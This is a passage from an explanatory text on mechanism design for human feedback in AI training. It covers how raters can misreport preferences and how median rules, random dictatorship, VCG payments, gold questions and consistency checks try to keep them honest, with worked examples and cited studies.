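A better way of counting votes would not remove the problem, because nearly every voting rule sometimes rewards misreporting. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved this in the 1970s. Their theorem covers any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, provided that at least three options can win and people may hold any ranking. Under such a rule, either someone can sometimes gain by misreporting, or one person is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always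 wins.

If only two options can win, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it. The theorem also does not cover rules that use chance or money, or cases where people's preferences follow a known pattern. Researchers have tried all of these for AI training.

### Why exaggeration can't move a median

One such pattern, single-peaked preferences, is common when the options lie on a line. Each person has one favourite point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it in either direction.

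Suppose five raters say how often the chatbot should recommend immediate radiotherapy to men like our patient. Their honest answers are 20%, 35%, 40%, 55% and 70%, and the company adopts the median, which is 40%. Our oncologist wants 55%. If the oncologist says 100% instead, the median is still 40%. The oncologist can move the median only by reporting less than 40%, which lowers it. If the company used the average, honest answers would give 44%, and the oncologist could raise that to 53% by reporting 100%.

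Given the other four reports, the oncologist can only obtain a figure from 35% to 40%, and reporting honestly secures 40%. Every strategyproof rule works this way, according to a classical principle that Wojtowicz and colleagues apply to AI training. The other people's reports fix the set of outcomes a rater can obtain, and the rule gives the rater their favourite from that set.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that the median has few alternatives among rules that ask each person only for their favourite point. If such a rule is strategyproof, treats everyone alike and never picks a point when another would make someone better off and nobody worse off, it must be a median of the reports and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than people.

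A company could use the fixed ballots to add its own evidence or caution. If it had good reason to think the right figure was 30%, it could add two ballots at 30%, and the median of the seven would be 35%. Four fixed ballots at zero would make the median equal the lowest of the five reports, which might suit a dangerous behaviour that a single rater should be able to veto. Honest reporting remains best in both cases because the fixed ballots don't depend on what anyone reports.

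Moulin left open the case where outcomes differ in more than one way. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) covers several dimensions, provided that preferences are separable, meaning that what a person wants on one scale doesn't depend on the result on another. A company can then take a median on each scale. A rater who likes long answers only when the language is plain does not have separable preferences. One standard model assumes that people's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal. If that model allows even slight interactions between the scales, the only rules that respect unanimous wishes and make honesty everyone's best choice are again those with a dictator.

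### One false dislike

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, studies raters who compare chatbot answers. This case is harder than one where each rater reports a point on a line, because an answer has many features and the company has to use many labels to infer what raters value. In the paper's model, a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of its features, and the company wants the chatbot to maximise welfare, the total of all the raters' scores.

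Suppose the two features are detail and plain language. The first rater cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and the second cares only about plain language, with weights (0, 1). The chatbot can give answer a, with features (1/2, 1/2), or answer b, with features (3/4, 0), which is more detailed but hard to read.

| | First rater's score | Second rater's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
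| Answer b | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

If both raters are honest, the company chooses a. But suppose the first rater labels as if their weights were (1, −1), pretending to dislike plain language. Answer a now seems worth nothing to this rater, so its apparent total falls to 1/2. The total for b stays at 3/4, so the company chooses b instead. The first rater's score rises from 1/2 to 3/4, the second rater's falls to zero, and total welfare falls from 1 to 3/4.

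The first rater lies about a feature they don't care about, so the lie has no downside for them. Limiting how strongly each rater can express themselves wouldn't stop it. If the company shrank the false weights to the same overall length as the honest ones, they would be about (0.71, −0.71), and b would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

Choosing the answer that is best for the worst-off rater doesn't stop dishonest labelling either. Suppose the second rater now values both features equally, with weights (1/2, 1/2). Answer a gives both raters 1/2, and b gives the second rater only 3/8, so this rule should choose a. If the first rater again pretends to dislike plain language, a seems to give that rater nothing, and the rule chooses b.

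One dishonest rater can do much more damage than this. Suppose ten raters each care mildly about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about humour. The choice is between an answer that is almost perfectly accurate and one that is inaccurate, beautifully formatted and very slightly funny, with a humour score of 0.01. Nobody cares about formatting, but if the eleventh rater pretends to care about it intensely, that false weight can outweigh the ten honest ones and make the second answer win. The eleventh rater then gains 0.01 and the others together lose almost 1. This is a contrived worst case, and it depends on letting one person report a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's.

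### What strategyproofness can cost

Kleine Buening and colleagues used the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof training method with k raters will in the worst case lose at least (k − 1)/k of the welfare that the best chatbot could provide. That is 80% with five raters and 99% with a hundred, even with unlimited data.

To see where the figure comes from, suppose one of five raters is a dictator, who values answer A at about 1 and answer B at slightly less. The other four value B at about 1 and A at 0. The dictator chooses A, which gives the five raters a total value of about 1, when B would have given them nearly 5.

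Choosing the dictator at random doesn't fix this. Suppose each of the five raters has a different favourite that is worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all five value the same second choice at 0.99. Whoever is chosen picks their own favourite, for a total value of 1, even though the second choice would have given a total of 4.95.

The bound says nothing about how often such cases arise. To do better than the worst case, the researchers assume that the chatbot's features can vary independently, so that the company can turn each one up or down without affecting the rest. The company can then decide on each feature separately, and a median works again. Their algorithm has five steps:

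1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's labels, choosing the weights that make those labels as probable as possible.
2. Around each rater's fitted weights, mark out the range that the labels can't rule out. More labels make the range smaller.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's range and take the median on every feature. Doing this for all possible picks gives a set of possible medians.
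4. Score each way the chatbot could behave by whichever possible median rates it lowest.
5. Choose the behaviour with the highest of these scores.

If the company knew everyone's weights exactly, this would amount to a majority vote on each feature. Suppose five raters put weights of −0.5, −0.2, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 on caution. The median is −0.1, so the chatbot should be as incautious as possible. The rater at 0.4 could claim a weight of 100 without changing the result, and claiming a negative weight could only hurt them. Raters also gain nothing by faking a dislike of a feature they don't care about, because a lie about one feature no longer affects another.

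Real labels are noisy, so the guarantee is only approximate. The most that a rater can gain by lying is proportional to

κ √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels from each rater and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The factor κ is larger when the items shown to a rater leave some possible chatbot behaviours poorly tested. Halving the possible gain takes about four times as many labels per rater. The items must also cover every way the chatbot might behave, because a lie could steer it towards any of them, whereas ordinary training guarantees need good coverage only of the best behaviour.

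The remaining incentive to mislabel is fairly harmless. A rater who mildly likes caution might, by chance, appear to dislike it in a small set of labels, and can exaggerate to guard against this. Exaggerating doesn't change the direction of the preference, which is all this rule uses. The researchers prove that their bound on lost welfare still holds if raters exaggerate in this way.

To run the algorithm, the company must know which features matter and who supplied each label, and it needs enough labels from every rater to fit a separate model for each one. Part of the bound on lost welfare grows with the number of raters. If that number doubles, the company needs about four times as many labels from each rater, or eight times as many in total, to keep that part of the bound constant. A contractor who labels all year might supply enough, but someone who clicks on a reply in a chatbot app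 won't.

The assumption that features are independent is even stronger. A chatbot can't make its answers both complete and very short. In the example with two raters, the only available answers were a and b, so the company couldn't have both detail and plain language. The algorithm's guarantee doesn't cover that case.

The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. In the caution example, the weights add up to 0.4, so the group would gain from more caution, but the median gives it less. The researchers argue that this loss disappears as the pool grows, because the median of the raters' weights approaches the average. That is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but their proof doesn't properly handle lopsided ones. If 60% of raters have a weight of −0.1 and 40% have a weight of 0.3, the average is 0.06, but the median stays at −0.1 however many raters the company hires.

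### Voting on one question at a time

A company can avoid identifying features by letting raters vote separately on each question the chatbot will face. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is strategyproof under three conditions. Each question must have two possible answers, an extra vote for an answer must never make it less likely to win, and a unanimous vote must always win. A rater's vote on one question then has no effect on any other, so raters gain nothing by voting for the answer they like less. They also can't exaggerate, because a vote doesn't record how strongly they prefer an answer.

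A majority vote on each question meets these conditions. So does giving each answer with a probability equal to its share of the vote, which is equivalent to a random dictatorship, where the company picks one rater at random and gives the answers that this rater wants. The other raters' reports have no effect, and the chosen rater gets exactly what they asked for, so honesty is best. Raters don't need to know their chances of being picked, as long as the company fixes those chances in advance.

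The company could draw a new rater for each question instead of one for all of them. A single model that answers with some randomness can give every rater the same average benefit as this lottery, or as close to it as the company likes, so the company wouldn't have to run the lottery while people are using the chatbot. The proof assumes that raters' preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the company knows which questions users will ask.

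Under the conditions described earlier, ordinary pooled training approaches such a rule as raters become more decisive. The gap shrinks exponentially, according to the paper.

Random dictatorship makes honesty each rater's best choice, but it sometimes follows the minority. Suppose eight of ten raters prefer answer A, two prefer B, and all care equally. Always giving A produces a net benefit of 6 (satisfied raters minus dissatisfied ones). Random dictatorship gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, for an average net benefit of 3.6, which is 40% less.

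To measure this loss on real preferences, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a model to each person's choices in four data sets. They then compared a random dictatorship with the chatbot or allocation rule that would maximise total welfare, measuring benefits relative to choosing at random.

| What people chose between | Average gap between majority and minority | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Patients for a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
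| Chatbot answers | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Recipients of rescued food | 52 points | 31.0% |
| Victims in trolley problems | 41 points | 41.8% |

The more people agreed, the less benefit was lost by using the rule. For chatbot answers, based on data from 2,387 annotators, using it to make raters honest would lose about a quarter of the possible benefit. That is a large loss if most raters would have been honest anyway, though it is far below the theoretical worst case.

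In that worst case, a few people care intensely and many care slightly the other way. Suppose answer A is worth 10 more than B to one rater, and B is worth 1 more than A to each of nine others. The group should choose A, but a random dictator would choose B nine times out of ten, which is worse than tossing a coin. A majority vote would choose B every time. Neither rule can respond to the strength of the one rater's preference, because a rule that relied on raters' own reports of strength would encourage them to exaggerate.

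### Charging raters for their influence

Payments can give people a reason not to exaggerate. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine a company that trains one model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialties in the same city. Each group reports how many members it has and how much they value each possible answer. The company trains the model to maximise the total reported value minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

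Without payments, honest labelling is rarely the best choice. If a group likes some answers better than others but sees some value in all of them, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite, because the trained model then gives that answer less often.

The remedy is to charge each group for the harm it does to the others. The charge for group i is

(total for the others if the company trains without i) − (total for the others if the company trains with i),

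where both totals include the penalty for moving away from the original model. Economists know this approach as a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, or VCG, payment.

The charge removes the first rater's gain from falsely claiming to dislike plain language. If we ignore the penalty, the company would choose answer a without the first rater, which gives the second rater 1/2. If the first rater is honest, the company still chooses a, so the first rater is charged nothing and keeps 1/2. If the first rater lies, the company chooses b, which gives the first rater 3/4 and the second rater nothing. The first rater is then charged the second rater's loss of 1/2 and keeps 1/4. The second rater is also charged for influence when both are honest. Without the second rater, the company would choose b, which gives the first rater 3/4 instead of 1/2, so the second rater is charged 1/4 and keeps 1/4.

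Sun and colleagues prove that under this charge honesty is best for every group whatever the others report, and that an honest group never loses by taking part. They also show that, for common penalties, any other payment that makes honesty best can differ from this charge only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. A company can't easily bill its contractors, but it could therefore pay them a fixed fee and deduct the charge.

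Small errors in the reported values create little incentive to lie. If noise changes each reported value by at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε in total by lying about its values. With values between 0 and 1 and errors of up to 0.01, that is at most 0.02 per member, which may not be worth the trouble of working out a good lie.

To compute the charges, the company has to find out what model it would have trained without each group, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. The company could instead compare the final model with versions saved during the main run, which needs no extra runs but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Or it could stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may leave the company paying some groups.

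The researchers tested the scheme with Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. In one test, a group that wanted harmless answers shared the model with a group that wanted funny ones. In another, the two groups wanted different qualities in summaries. A group could lie by overstating its size or by pushing its reported values away from the other group's. Either lie produced a model the group liked better but raised its charge by more than it gained, so honest reporting was the best choice in every case. The groups were reward models with preset interests, so the tests confirm that the charges work as calculated but don't show how people would respond to them.

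The scheme suits human raters less well than hospitals. Hospitals that share a model want to use it and can put a price on a better one. A contractor may care about the chatbot's behaviour for political or professional reasons that are hard to express in dollars, and may not understand the deduction. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoided payments because they consider them often impractical. In a pool of thousands, each rater would also have so little influence that the deduction would usually be tiny, although the gain from lying would be tiny too.

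### When one rater's evidence changes what another wants

All of these rules take each rater's preferences as given. That works for raters who represent the public and for customers who know what they need from a product, but not for the three doctors when they want to know whether the chatbot's advice is correct.

A majority vote between two options is strategyproof when each voter has a fixed preference between them. The raters who judged fluent answers had no fixed preference between "correct" and "wrong", because they wanted whichever was true and a split among their colleagues would have changed their minds. They could therefore help their group by voting "wrong" after a favourable signal. Economists say that people have interdependent values when one person's private signal affects what another would want.

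The median has the same weakness. Suppose three doctors each assess a third of the evidence on how often the chatbot should recommend radiotherapy. Each assessment is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and the right figure is the average of the three. All three doctors want the chatbot to use that figure, but the company takes the median of their reports.

If everyone reports honestly, a doctor whose assessment is 90 provides the median only when one colleague is below 90 and the other above it. The lower colleague's assessment will then be 45 on average and the higher one's 95, so the right figure is about 77. The doctor should therefore report less than 90. In equilibrium, each doctor reports a figure a third of the way from their own assessment towards 50, even though none of them is biased and the rule is supposed to make honesty best.

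If the company took the average, the same doctors would report honestly and the result would be exactly right. The average does badly when each doctor instead wants the result to match only their own assessment. A doctor whose assessment was 60 would then report 80, and anyone above about 67 would report 100. If the company took the median, all three of these doctors would report honestly. The table gives the typical distance between the result and the average of the three assessments, which is the best outcome for the group in both cases.

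| | Company uses the average | Company uses the median |
|---|---|---|
| Each doctor wants their own assessment | 11.1 points | 10.5 points |
| All want the average of the three | 0 points | 7.5 points |

*Collective Decisions with Interdependent Valuations* (Grüner and Kiel, 2004) examines cases between private tastes and shared evidence. In its model, a person's private information mainly concerns their own ideal outcome but also shifts everyone else's, and the paper compares the average with the median as the effect on others varies. The average does better when biases are small. In the table, the median is slightly better with private tastes and the average is much better with shared evidence, so a company unsure which case it faces has some reason to prefer the average. This could change with larger groups or stronger biases.

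The company might also keep the average but limit how extreme a report can be. In *Continuous decisions by a committee*, Rosar (2015) found that an average with the best possible limits on reports outperforms the median when information is uniformly distributed. To set those limits, the company needs to know how far raters' interests diverge.

Shared evidence also makes the details of a procedure matter more. Gershkov, Kleiner and colleagues (2023), in *Voting with interdependent values*, studied voters whose favourite outcome depends on their own signal and on the average of everyone else's. Several standard voting procedures give the same result when people know their own preferences, but very different results in this setting, because voters learn different things about one another as they vote. A company therefore can't assume that a procedure will keep its good properties when the raters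 are experts pooling evidence.

A random dictatorship still encourages honesty when everyone wants the right answer. A rater's report matters only if the company draws that rater, and then it alone decides the result, so their best guess is the best report. But the rule ignores the other raters' evidence. With three raters who are each right 70% of the time, the result is right only 70% of the time, compared with 78% for an honest majority vote.

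### Why payments don't solve it

Charging raters for their influence can also fail to make honest labelling their best choice. Suppose the oncologist overstates how well radiotherapy did in the trial that only the oncologist has read. The company would then conclude that more radiotherapy is better for everyone, including the people whose losses the oncologist is supposed to pay for. The lie would therefore change the chatbot's advice and also reduce the oncologist's charge for changing it.

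A better payment formula can't generally fix this. In *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006) looked for rules, with any payments allowed, under which each person does best by being honest if the others are honest, whatever information the others have. They proved that when each person's signal has more than one part and people's values depend on each other's signals, the only such rules that don't involve chance are constant ones, which choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports. The only exceptions are special combinations of preferences, where a small change in the preferences would restore the result.

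The oncologist's case shows part of the reason. Suppose the oncologist's wish for radiotherapy depends on e + t, where e is the strength of their evidence for it and t is the strength of their personal stake in it. An oncologist with strong evidence and no stake (e = 10, t = 0) wants it as much as one with no evidence and a strong stake (e = 0, t = 10), so both will choose the same item from any menu of outcomes and prices the company offers. But the other doctors should change their minds only in the first case. As Bikhchandani explains, a single number can't capture everything in a person's private information that matters both to that person and to others.

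Every other doctor who has both evidence and a personal interest causes the same difficulty, and each trades one off against the other at a different rate. The company needs a single dividing line between "radiotherapy" and "wait" that matches all of their trade-offs. Jehiel and colleagues show that these rates would have to be the same for everyone involved, which hardly ever happens.

Their standard is very demanding because it requires that nobody regret being honest, even after learning everyone else's evidence. *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation* (2007), by the same economists, gives an example in which a weaker standard can be met. This standard requires only that people have no regrets given what the procedure itself reveals about the others. A company that keeps raters' labels secret from one another might therefore be able to use rules that would fail if everyone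 could see everything.

McLean and Postlewaite (2015) also show, in *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, that small changes to VCG payments make honesty worthwhile again when people are "informationally small", meaning that no single person's evidence matters much. In the first stage, the company collects the part of each person's information that affects others and shows it to everyone. People then know what they want, and in the second stage the company can use the usual VCG payments to find out what that is.

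For the three doctors, this would mean asking what they know about radiotherapy before asking what the chatbot should say. If a hundred urologists had followed similar patients, each would be informationally small, because the other 99 could supply nearly the same evidence. The oncologist is not informationally small, because no one else has read the trial, and a small payment might not outweigh the benefit of misdescribing it. In that case the company would do better to ask for a copy of the trial.

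## Can checks against known answers keep paid raters honest?

A company that can't find a training rule to reward honesty can still check some labels against answers it already knows and pay raters less when they get those labels wrong. One label in a large pool hardly moves the training target, so even a small loss of pay can outweigh what a biased rater gains by lying. But the company has to know the right answers, and sometimes it has only its own opinion.

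### What a false label has to cost

Honesty pays when the expected loss of pay from a false label is larger than what the rater gains by moving the training target. The averaging model gives the size of the gain. Suppose n labels set the target, so that one false label moves it by about 1/n, and the other raters are honest. If the target ends up where the facts put it, a rater with bias b loses s × b², where s is the rater's stake, which converts squared distance into money. One false label shortens the distance to b − 1/n, so the rater gains

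s × [b² − (b − 1/n)²] = s × (2b/n − 1/n²).

In a large pool, this is about 2b/n times the stake.

Now suppose the company knows the answer to a share g of the items, and deducts F from a rater's pay for each of these that the rater gets wrong. Honest raters get some of them wrong too. If a rater's own assessment matches the known answer with probability a, reversing it raises the chance of an error from 1 − a to a. A false label therefore costs g(2a − 1)F on average, and honesty is best if

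g(2a − 1)F ≥ s(2b/n − 1/n²).

Suppose our oncologist has a bias of 0.15 and values getting the outcome they want at $225, so s is $10,000. The company knows the answer to one item in 20, and a careful rater matches that answer 95% of the time.

| Labels that set the target | Gain from one false label | Smallest penalty that deters it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $29.00 | $644 |
| 1,000 | $2.99 | $66 |
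| 10,000 | $0.30 | $6.67 |

The penalty needed for each label shrinks as the pool grows, but the total the company puts at risk across all labels stays at about $65,000. Very little of that money changes hands if everyone is honest. Honest mistakes would cost raters less than two cents per label in the largest pool and about $1.60 in the smallest, and the company would have to raise their basic pay to make up for this. All these figures come from the models and an invented stake, not from any measurement of what raters would pay to change a chatbot.

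The checks are much weaker against a rater with a large stake. A rater with shares in a company that makes radiotherapy machines might have a stake a thousand times the oncologist's, and would gain $300 from each false label even in the largest pool. Deterring that would take a penalty of about $6,700, but a contractor can't lose more than the job is worth. Because a rater can be dismissed only once, an oncologist who expects dismissal anyway has nothing more to lose by falsifying the 1,500 labels it takes to move the largest pool by 15 points, and would come out ahead if the job was worth less than $225. Deleting every label from a dismissed rater would remove that gain.

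Raters also gain more from lying if they act together. If 50 of them share the oncologist's wishes, each false label in the largest pool is worth 30 cents to each of them, or $15 to the group. Each would still rather leave the lying to the other 49, so they need a way to enforce an agreement to lie. If everyone in the pool took part, a false label would be worth 2bs to the group, or $3,000, whatever the pool's size.

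The penalty also deters lies only on items the company might check. An oncologist who lies only about radiotherapy risks no penalty if the checked items never include it. The company can't easily add a check question about a patient like ours, because doctors in different specialties disagree about what he should do.

### Gold questions

A gold question is an item with a known answer that a company mixes in with ordinary items to check a rater. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how gold questions can make idle raters work. In their model, a rater decides how much care to take. The company can't see this, so it estimates the rater's care from the answers to the gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

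Suppose a rater labels some items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. On gold questions, a careful label is always right. The company pays the bonus to anyone who gets at least 90% of the gold questions right, which is the average score of a rater who labels 80% of the items carefully. Half the bonus would exactly compensate a rater for the effort of labeling every item carefully, and labeling fewer items carefully would take proportionately less effort.

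With 100 gold questions, the rater does best by labeling 91% of the items carefully, which leaves a 0.65% chance of missing the bonus. If the company asked 400 gold questions and the rater took the same care, that chance would fall to about two in a million, the sort of exponential improvement that ordinary statistics predicts. But a longer test also makes it safer to aim just above the pass mark, so the rater cuts back to 87% and accepts a 0.4% chance of missing the bonus. With 10,000 gold questions, the rater labels just 82% of the items carefully.

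To keep the rater taking care over 91% of the items, the company would have to raise the pass mark towards 95.5%, such a rater's average score, as it added gold questions. Some careful raters would still miss the bonus through bad luck, so the company would have to pay them more to accept that risk. Liu and colleagues proved that the company's loss, compared with a company that could observe care directly, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(m log m), where m is the number of gold questions, and that no choice of pass mark and bonus can guarantee a faster rate. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 would cut the loss by a factor of about 14.

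Their theory also suggests that gold questions should have nearly certain answers, because a careful rater may simply disagree with the majority on a close comparison. The questions should also look like the others, or raters will take care only over the gold ones. To find suitable items, the researchers scored pairs of answers with an existing reward model and kept the pairs on which it was most confident. On most of the six data sets they tried, the model matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. They suggest that human experts then review the selection.

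Meeting both criteria is hard because an unusually obvious answer is a clue that the question is gold. A partisan rater could answer the obvious items honestly and slant the close ones. The company also needs human labels most on the close items, since its reward model already gets the obvious ones right.

The researchers recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. For each of nine questions, participants chose the safer of two chatbot replies. Two of the nine were gold questions, with known answers, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus of half the basic pay. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added line that called each one an attention check and told them which reply to choose.

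Among people with disguised gold questions, those who got both right were 92.2% accurate on the other seven questions, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With the labelled attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions therefore separated careful from careless raters somewhat better, but the 11-point gap amounts to less than one extra mistake per person over seven questions. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The other seven questions had fairly clear answers, so it also can't show how well gold questions predict a rater's accuracy on hard ones.

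A badly designed check can also reward a false label. The raters' task was to choose the safer reply, but the instruction in one attention check was to choose a reply that explained how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad. Raters could earn the bonus only by giving a label they can't have believed.

### Asking the same rater twice

Many comparisons have no answer certain enough for a gold question. The company could ask an expert to label some of a rater's items again, but the results are hard to interpret when the choice is close. Suppose a careful rater and the expert would each prefer answer A 70% of the time. They will agree on 58% of such items, while a rater who picks at random will agree with the expert on 50%.

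*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by several of the same researchers, estimates how many items an expert would have to check to tell a careful rater from a somewhat careless one. For three of four public data sets, the expert would have to check 100 to 500 items per rater, even with the best conceivable test. If a rater produces about 1,000 labels a week, that is 10 to 50 percent of a week's labels, and the company might as well pay the experts to do the labelling.

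The researchers propose showing the rater some items twice and counting how often the two labels match. If the rater takes care over a share η of items, and gives a different label the second time on a share δ/2 of those, the labels match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

A rater who takes care over every item but changes their mind on one in ten will match their own earlier answers 90% of the time, and a rater who tosses a coin will match 50% of the time. The gap is 40 points, compared with 8 points for the expert's check, so the company would need about a twenty-fifth as many items for an equally precise estimate, and it wouldn't have to pay an expert.

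But the check measures only how consistent a rater is. An oncologist who marks every radiotherapy answer correct will give matching labels every time, and so will a rater who always picks the longer answer. The model covers neither case because it assumes every careless label is chosen at random.

The check can also penalise careful raters. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people often form a preference on the spot from cues in the question, especially on matters of value, so a rater who reads carefully both times may still give two different answers. In their data, leaving out inconsistent raters changed many majority verdicts, so a company that pays for consistency may also change what it trains the chatbot to do.

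A company can pay raters for each correct gold answer or matching label instead of paying a bonus for reaching a pass mark. The company's loss from being unable to observe raters' care then shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of checks. Going from 100 checks to 200 halves that loss, but cuts it by only about a third under a bonus. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that no contract improves on the 1/m rate. According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, a pass mark still gives the company clearer control over the minimum care a rater will take.

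### Users who choose between two models

Neither kind of check works for people who pick the better of two replies while using a chatbot app, because they ask their own questions and the company can't make them judge the same pair of replies twice. *Users as Annotators* proposes taking the two replies from different models, one of which the company knows is better. Someone who reads both replies should pick the better model's reply more often than someone who clicks at random.

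Let μ be the share of comparisons in which an attentive person prefers the stronger model, and η a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The user then chooses the stronger model with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

If a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time (μ = 70%), a user who chooses it 60% of the time is about half attentive. A short record isn't enough to judge a user by, since someone choosing at random 20 times would have a 6% chance of picking the stronger model at least 14 times, which is the average for a fully attentive user. The proposed algorithm therefore alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and estimating how attentiveness varies across users. The company then trains only on labels from users it judges attentive.

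The company has to know μ to use the method. A fully attentive user with μ at 60% behaves like a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and μ at 100%, so the company can't tell them apart from clicks alone. The researchers suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ. Their main analysis also assumes that μ is the same for all users. A patient who likes the weaker model's shorter replies would break that assumption. If this patient preferred the weaker model half the time, the company would conclude that they were clicking at random and throw away their labels.

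The method also gives users no reason to take more care, since they earn nothing whether or not they are careful. It can only discard labels that look careless, so it would miss a user who always favoured radiotherapy, whichever model recommended it, but chose between the models normally on everything else.

### Raters who want influence

Some raters may care more about how much their labels count than about a bonus. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) studies people who misreport to gain influence. In one example, a navigation app asks drivers whether a road is congested and trains a language model on the weighted average of their answers. Road sensors later show the actual traffic, and the app then adjusts each driver's weight.

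Each driver reports a probability r. Let x be 1 if the road was congested and 0 if it wasn't. Once the app knows x, it multiplies the driver's weight by

1 − α(r − x)²,

where α sets how fast the weights change. With several questions in a round, the app uses the average squared error. A driver who thinks congestion is 60% likely can expect a squared error of 0.24 after reporting 60%, and 0.40 after reporting 100%. No report has a lower expected error than the honest one, so honesty gives the driver the highest expected weight.

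Similar formulas can reward exaggeration. Suppose the app instead gave a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the truth, half that to reports within 0.5, and nothing to the rest. A driver who honestly reported 60% would get an average weight of 0.3, but could get 0.6 by reporting 80%. Exaggeration also helps under Hedge, a standard method that shrinks weights exponentially with squared error. With a learning rate of 1, a driver who is 80% sure does best by reporting about 90%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the best report is 81%, so slow updating nearly removes the problem.

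Hao and Duan judge these methods by their regret, which is the app's total squared error minus that of the single best driver, whom nobody could have identified in advance. Under their rule, regret after T rounds with N drivers is at most

3√(T ln N / 2).

Total regret grows at most as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. With 50 drivers, the average is at most 0.19 after 500 rounds and 0.04 after 10,000.

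Regret can grow in proportion to time under two common alternatives. One estimates the truth from the majority's reports and gives more weight to drivers who were close to that estimate, so drivers gain by reporting what they expect most others to report. The other takes the median, which keeps drivers honest but never gives more weight to those who have been accurate.

Hao and Duan also tested their rule by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to identify busy wireless channels. The rule did better than the alternatives, but the reports came from data recorded by radio receivers, so the test doesn't show how people would behave.

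Our oncologist could build up a large weight by answering questions about drug doses honestly for months, then slant their answers about radiotherapy, when those answers would have more influence. Their weight would fall if the correct answers became known, but it could fall slowly. Suppose a colleague has a tenth of the oncologist's weight and a squared error that is 0.1 lower on average. With 50 raters and weights set for 10,000 rounds, the guarantee is consistent with the colleague taking about 1,200 rounds to overtake the oncologist.

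We might never learn whether radiotherapy was the right choice. If our patient has treatment now and his cancer doesn't return, nobody can tell whether it would have returned without treatment. Even a trial comparing many such men would take years. Hao and Duan's rule needs answers that someone can eventually verify, such as whether a road was congested, and they note that ordinary crowdsourced tasks have no equivalent of road sensors.

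The verification doesn't have to be perfect. If at most a share ε of the verified answers are wrong, and the errors are random, a rater's best report differs from their true belief by at most ε, and the average regret per round rises by at most 2ε. For example, if 5% of verified answers are wrong, a rater who is 90% sure of an answer does best to report 86%, the chance that the verified answer will match theirs. The guarantee doesn't cover checks whose errors are all in the same direction.

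### When the known answer is an opinion

To pass a check based on a road sensor, a rater has to work out what is true, but if the company's staff wrote the answers, the task is to work out what the staff think.

Suppose the staff's answers on one subject are more cautious than a urologist's experience suggests they should be, so that the urologist's own assessment matches theirs only 40% of the time. In the payment inequality, a is then 0.4 and 2a − 1 is negative. If one item in 20 is gold and each mistake costs $20, an honest label on this subject costs the urologist 20 cents more on average than a reversed one, so the penalty meant to deter lying rewards it. Telling raters which gold questions they got wrong would make this worse, because they would learn the staff's views faster.

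Coyne takes gold labels written by designers as a clear sign that raters are there to extend the designers' judgment. If so, a rater who learns to predict the designers' labels is doing the job. But if the company wants evidence that its designers don't have, checking against those labels rewards raters for repeating the designers' opinion.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used agreement with its own researchers to choose raters for InstructGPT. The researchers compared applicants' labels with their own on which texts were sensitive and which outputs were better. They also graded applicants' answers to sensitive prompts from 1 to 7. They looked for at least 75% agreement and an average grade of 6, but treated both as soft cut-offs and made the final choice subjectively.

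How well such a cut-off works depends on how often the researchers are right. Suppose they are right on 95% of yes-or-no questions. An applicant who is also right 95% of the time, but makes unrelated mistakes, will agree with them about 90% of the time and pass. If the researchers are right only 70% of the time, the same applicant will agree with them 68% of the time and fall below the cut-off. An applicant who shares all of their misconceptions will agree with them every time and pass, despite being right only 70% of the time. Screening by agreement selects accurate raters when the researchers already know the answers, but can reject them when the company most needs outside knowledge. It also makes later agreement between raters less informative, because the company chose them partly for agreeing with the same researchers.

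OpenAI's researchers also asked applicants which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech. Coyne finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of the test, since the question is meant to find knowledge that applicants bring themselves, while the other criteria reward agreement with the researchers.

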